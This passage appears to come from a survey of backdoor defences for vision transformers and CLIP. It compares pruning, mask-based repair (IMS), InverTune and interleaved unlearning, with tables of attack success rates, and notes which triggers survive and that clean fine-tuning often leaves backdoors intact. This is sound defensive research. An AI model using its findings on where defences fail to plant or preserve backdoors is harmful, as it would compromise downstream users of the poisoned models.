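*PASTA* adapted both older methods to transformers by pruning units in the perceptrons and tested them on its own faint patch-sized trigger. With fine-pruning, clean accuracy usually fell faster than the attack success rate. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy dropped almost to zero while the backdoor still worked on most images. On the other three datasets, the backdoor eventually disappeared, but accuracy also fell. *PASTA* describes only the pruning step, and retraining might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

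The ANP test used ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10. Removing 10% of the units cut clean accuracy to 27.6% but lowered the attack success rate by only 10.6 points. With 20% removed, clean accuracy was 10%, and attack success fell to zero only because the model could no longer classify images. Random guessing would have left attack success at about 10%, so the model probably gave almost every image the same class, which was not the target.

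*PASTA* suggests that the same units serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification. By contrast, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes ordinary and backdoor knowledge as separate from the start when an attacker fine-tunes a clean pretrained transformer on poisoned data. Both could be right. Karayalçin and colleagues disabled most backdoors in their experiments by deleting one direction, with little loss of overall accuracy, so a backdoor can be largely separate as a direction even if it shares its units with ordinary classification.

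The collapse does not prove that transformers cannot be pruned. *PASTA* used the smallest standard model and a trigger designed to be hard to find, and it did not run the same ANP test on a convolutional network. Li also failed to reproduce another pruning defence, RNP, on vision transformers. But in tests by Dunnett and colleagues, RNP left a median attack success rate of 71–81% on convolutional networks, so architecture may not be the main reason for Li's result.

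### A mask and its inverse

IMS learns two complementary versions of the pruned model. One should keep the ordinary classifier and lose the backdoor. The other should lose the classifier and keep the backdoor, which helps the defender check that the method has separated the right parts. For each unit, the method learns two numbers between 0 and 1, a and s:

mask = σ(k(a − ½)) + s σ(k(½ − a))

inverse = σ(k(½ − a)) + s σ(k(a − ½))

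The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a large k makes it act almost like a switch. The results are then approximately:

| a | s | Mask | Inverse | Treatment of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Kept for ordinary classification |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Removed as part of the backdoor |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shared, so never removed |

The third row matters because both tasks use most of a network's units. Without shared units, the mask and its inverse would have to split the whole model into two working networks.

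The defender has no triggered images, so IMS creates substitutes:

1. It sets the masks so that the pruned model agrees with the original on clean images, while the inverse model does not.
2. For each clean image, it searches for a change that alters the original model's prediction and has the same effect on the inverse model. Such a change has to rely on parts that ordinary classification does not need, which should include the backdoor.
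3. It adjusts the masks until the pruned model gives the changed images their original classes.

In a preliminary test, Dunnett and colleagues pruned ViT-B/16 models trained on German traffic signs with 10% of the data poisoned. They removed individual numbers in the token vectors within each block of the network, rather than perceptron units. They tested this against a pasted square, the colour-rounding trigger BPP and an input-aware attack, which gives each image its own visible pattern.

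| Trigger | Attack success, 2 clean images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | 2.2% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| BPP | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Input-aware | 67.4% | 73.4% | 67.3% |

The median loss of clean accuracy was at most 4 on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 100 (complete loss). The first two results are impressive because they required only two images per class, or 86 in total. They are also a little surprising, because individual numbers in the tokens should be the worst target for deletion if features are spread across them. The masks may delete a combination of numbers that happens to weaken the trigger, or these triggers may depend on fewer numbers than the even-spread example assumes. The input-aware attack mostly survived, and using fifty times as many clean images made no difference, so the defence did not fail for lack of data.

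### Tuning only the units that react

InverTune repairs CLIP by changing the units that respond to a reconstructed trigger, without deleting them. After the search for the trigger, Sun, Li and colleagues compare the model's activations on clean images and on the same images with the reconstructed trigger. For each layer they calculate

difference = ‖μ_clean − μ_triggered‖ / ‖μ_clean‖

where each μ is the layer's average activation. They select layers whose difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all layers. If the mean were 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.05, a layer with a difference of 0.18 would qualify and one with 0.12 would not. Within the selected layers, a clustering method groups units that react to the trigger in similar ways and picks out the sensitive ones.

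The method then retrains only those units, using the loss

Σ (a_clean − a_triggered)² + 0.5 × (new similarity − old similarity)²

The first part makes the sensitive units respond the same way with and without the trigger. The second keeps the match between each image and its text close to what it was before the repair. The second part is essential because, when Sun, Li and colleagues left it out, clean accuracy fell almost to zero along with attack success.

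The tuning step needs one batch of 64 clean images, but the whole procedure uses 50,000. The other defences in the comparison used ten times as many. The table gives the attack success rate of BadCLIP's local trigger after each repair, on two convolutional and two transformer versions of CLIP.

| Repair | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 83.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
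| Plain fine-tuning | 86.0% | 58.3% | 83.8% | 91.6% |
| CleanCLIP | 75.2% | 42.5% | 80.3% | 79.4% |
| CleanerCLIP | 21.2% | 3.3% | 31.2% | 64.6% |
| PAR | 17.8% | 1.2% | 18.1% | 76.4% |
| InverTune | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

This is one of the few comparisons of the same repairs on convolutional networks and transformers, and it does not show a consistent difference between the two. Most of the older methods worked about as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet50. They worked best on ResNet101, where the attack was also weakest before repair. CleanerCLIP and PAR did far worse on ViT-B/32 than on ViT-B/16, although both networks are transformers.

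InverTune removed the backdoor from all four models, but the transformers lost more clean accuracy than the ResNets. Accuracy fell from 66.8% to 59.8% on ViT-B/16 and from 61.0% to 54.8% on ViT-B/32, compared with losses of 3.1 and 3.4 points on the ResNets. The transformer tests covered only BadCLIP, so they don't show how well the repair works on a transformer with a spread trigger.

The repair depends heavily on the quality of the reconstructed trigger. On ResNet50, Sun, Li and colleagues replaced the reconstructed trigger with the general disruptive pattern that InverTune uses to identify the target class. The repaired models still responded to the real triggers 53% of the time on average across six attacks.

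### Unlearning while the model trains

Li's interleaved ensemble unlearning prevents a backdoor instead of repairing a finished model. The defender uses it while fine-tuning a pretrained transformer on data that may be poisoned. The method needs no clean images.

First, the defender builds a shallow transformer from the first layer of a pretrained one and fine-tunes it on the untrusted data. A network this simple has difficulty learning to recognise real objects but easily learns to link a trigger to a class, so it tends to be confident only about triggered images. The defender then freezes it and uses it to screen the main model's training images. If the shallow network gives any class a probability above 0.95, the image goes into a queue. Otherwise, the main model learns from it as usual. Whenever the queue fills a batch, the defender adjusts the main model's weights to make the given labels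 of those images less likely.

Li compared this with two general defences on a small ViT. I-BAU repairs a trained model by searching for changes to clean images that cause errors, then training the model to resist them. ABL sets aside the images that a model learns most easily, then makes the model unlearn them after training. Each cell gives the average attack success rate across eleven attacks, followed by clean accuracy.

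| Dataset | No defence | I-BAU | ABL | Interleaved unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6%, 97.4% | 31.6%, 94.1% | 58.2%, 91.5% | 0.2%, 97.2% |
| GTSRB | 99.5%, 95.2% | 8.1%, 93.6% | 35.5%, 90.0% | 12.0%, 84.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 96.8%, 66.0% | 57.3%, 53.2% | 34.9%, 59.9% | 1.0%, 64.3% |

I-BAU's averages combine very different outcomes. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate of a white-square trigger from 97.5% to 10.1%, about the rate for a model without a backdoor, but a patterned square still worked 91.8% of the time. Against the hidden-message trigger SSBA on TinyImageNet, it reduced clean accuracy to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes, yet the model still assigned 87.2% of triggered images to the attacker's target class.

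Interleaved unlearning did much better on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but some of its attack success rates look too low. A model without a backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, yet the rate after unlearning was 0.0% for five of the eleven attacks. If Li counted target-class images in the same way for every defence, the model had learned to avoid the target class whenever the trigger appeared, rather than forgetting the trigger. That stops the attack, but the part of the network that detects the trigger may still be there.

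The gate also depends on the trigger being much easier to learn than the real classes. Traffic signs are simple, so the shallow network is confident about many clean ones too, and the main model then unlearns useful images. This probably explains the ten-point loss of accuracy on GTSRB. SSBA still worked 100% of the time there, while the average for the other ten attacks was about 3%. A warping attack on CIFAR-10 worked 72.8% of the time without the defence and 26.0% with it. Li attributes this to the attack being weak, which makes the poisoned images harder to pick out.

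Adding a second layer to the gate reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 98.2% to 56.1% in the white-square experiment, because the deeper gate was confident about more clean images. Raising the threshold to 0.99 brought it back up to 97.7%. With the standard gate, accuracy was 88.3% when only 2% of the data was poisoned, so a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate risks damaging the model to prevent a fairly small attack.

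### Is fine-tuning on clean data a safeguard?

Many users fine-tune a downloaded model anyway, but this may not remove a backdoor. In the CLIP comparison, BadCLIP still worked on 84% and 92% of images for the two transformers after plain fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning did little better on ResNet50, so the problem is not limited to transformers.

Wu and colleagues offer an explanation from their work on PreAct-ResNet18. They fine-tuned backdoored models on 5% of the clean training data and found that the attack success rate after fine-tuning first rose with the poisoning rate, then fell sharply. For one clean-label attack, they compared a model trained with 5% of its data poisoned to one trained with 10% poisoned. Before fine-tuning, the first model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly and the second only 92%. Fine-tuning changed the second model and weakened its backdoor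 much more.

With the usual classification loss, the gradient on the correct class's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. An image with p = 0.6 therefore produces a gradient forty times as large as one with p = 0.99. A good backdoored model makes few mistakes on clean images, so training on them changes its weights little. Pretrained transformers often reach high clean accuracy, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on a familiar task will leave many of their backdoors in place. A very different task would change the weights more, but it is hard to predict how much they must change to remove an unknown backdoor.

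Retraining can work if it is designed to disturb the backdoor. FT-SAM, one such method, fits the clean images while also favouring weights that still work well when shifted slightly. On convolutional networks, it cut the median attack success rate to 3.3% using 100 clean images per class, with no median loss of accuracy.

Fine-tuning can even activate a dormant backdoor like those of Jin and colleagues. A repair may also fail later if further training restores the backdoor. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) tries to prevent this in both convolutional networks and vision transformers with a two-stage method. The method first retrains the model to widen the gap between its scores for the backdoor's target class and for the other classes. It then removes the channels linked to the target class that changed most during retraining, so that later fine-tuning has less of the old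 backdoor to rebuild from.
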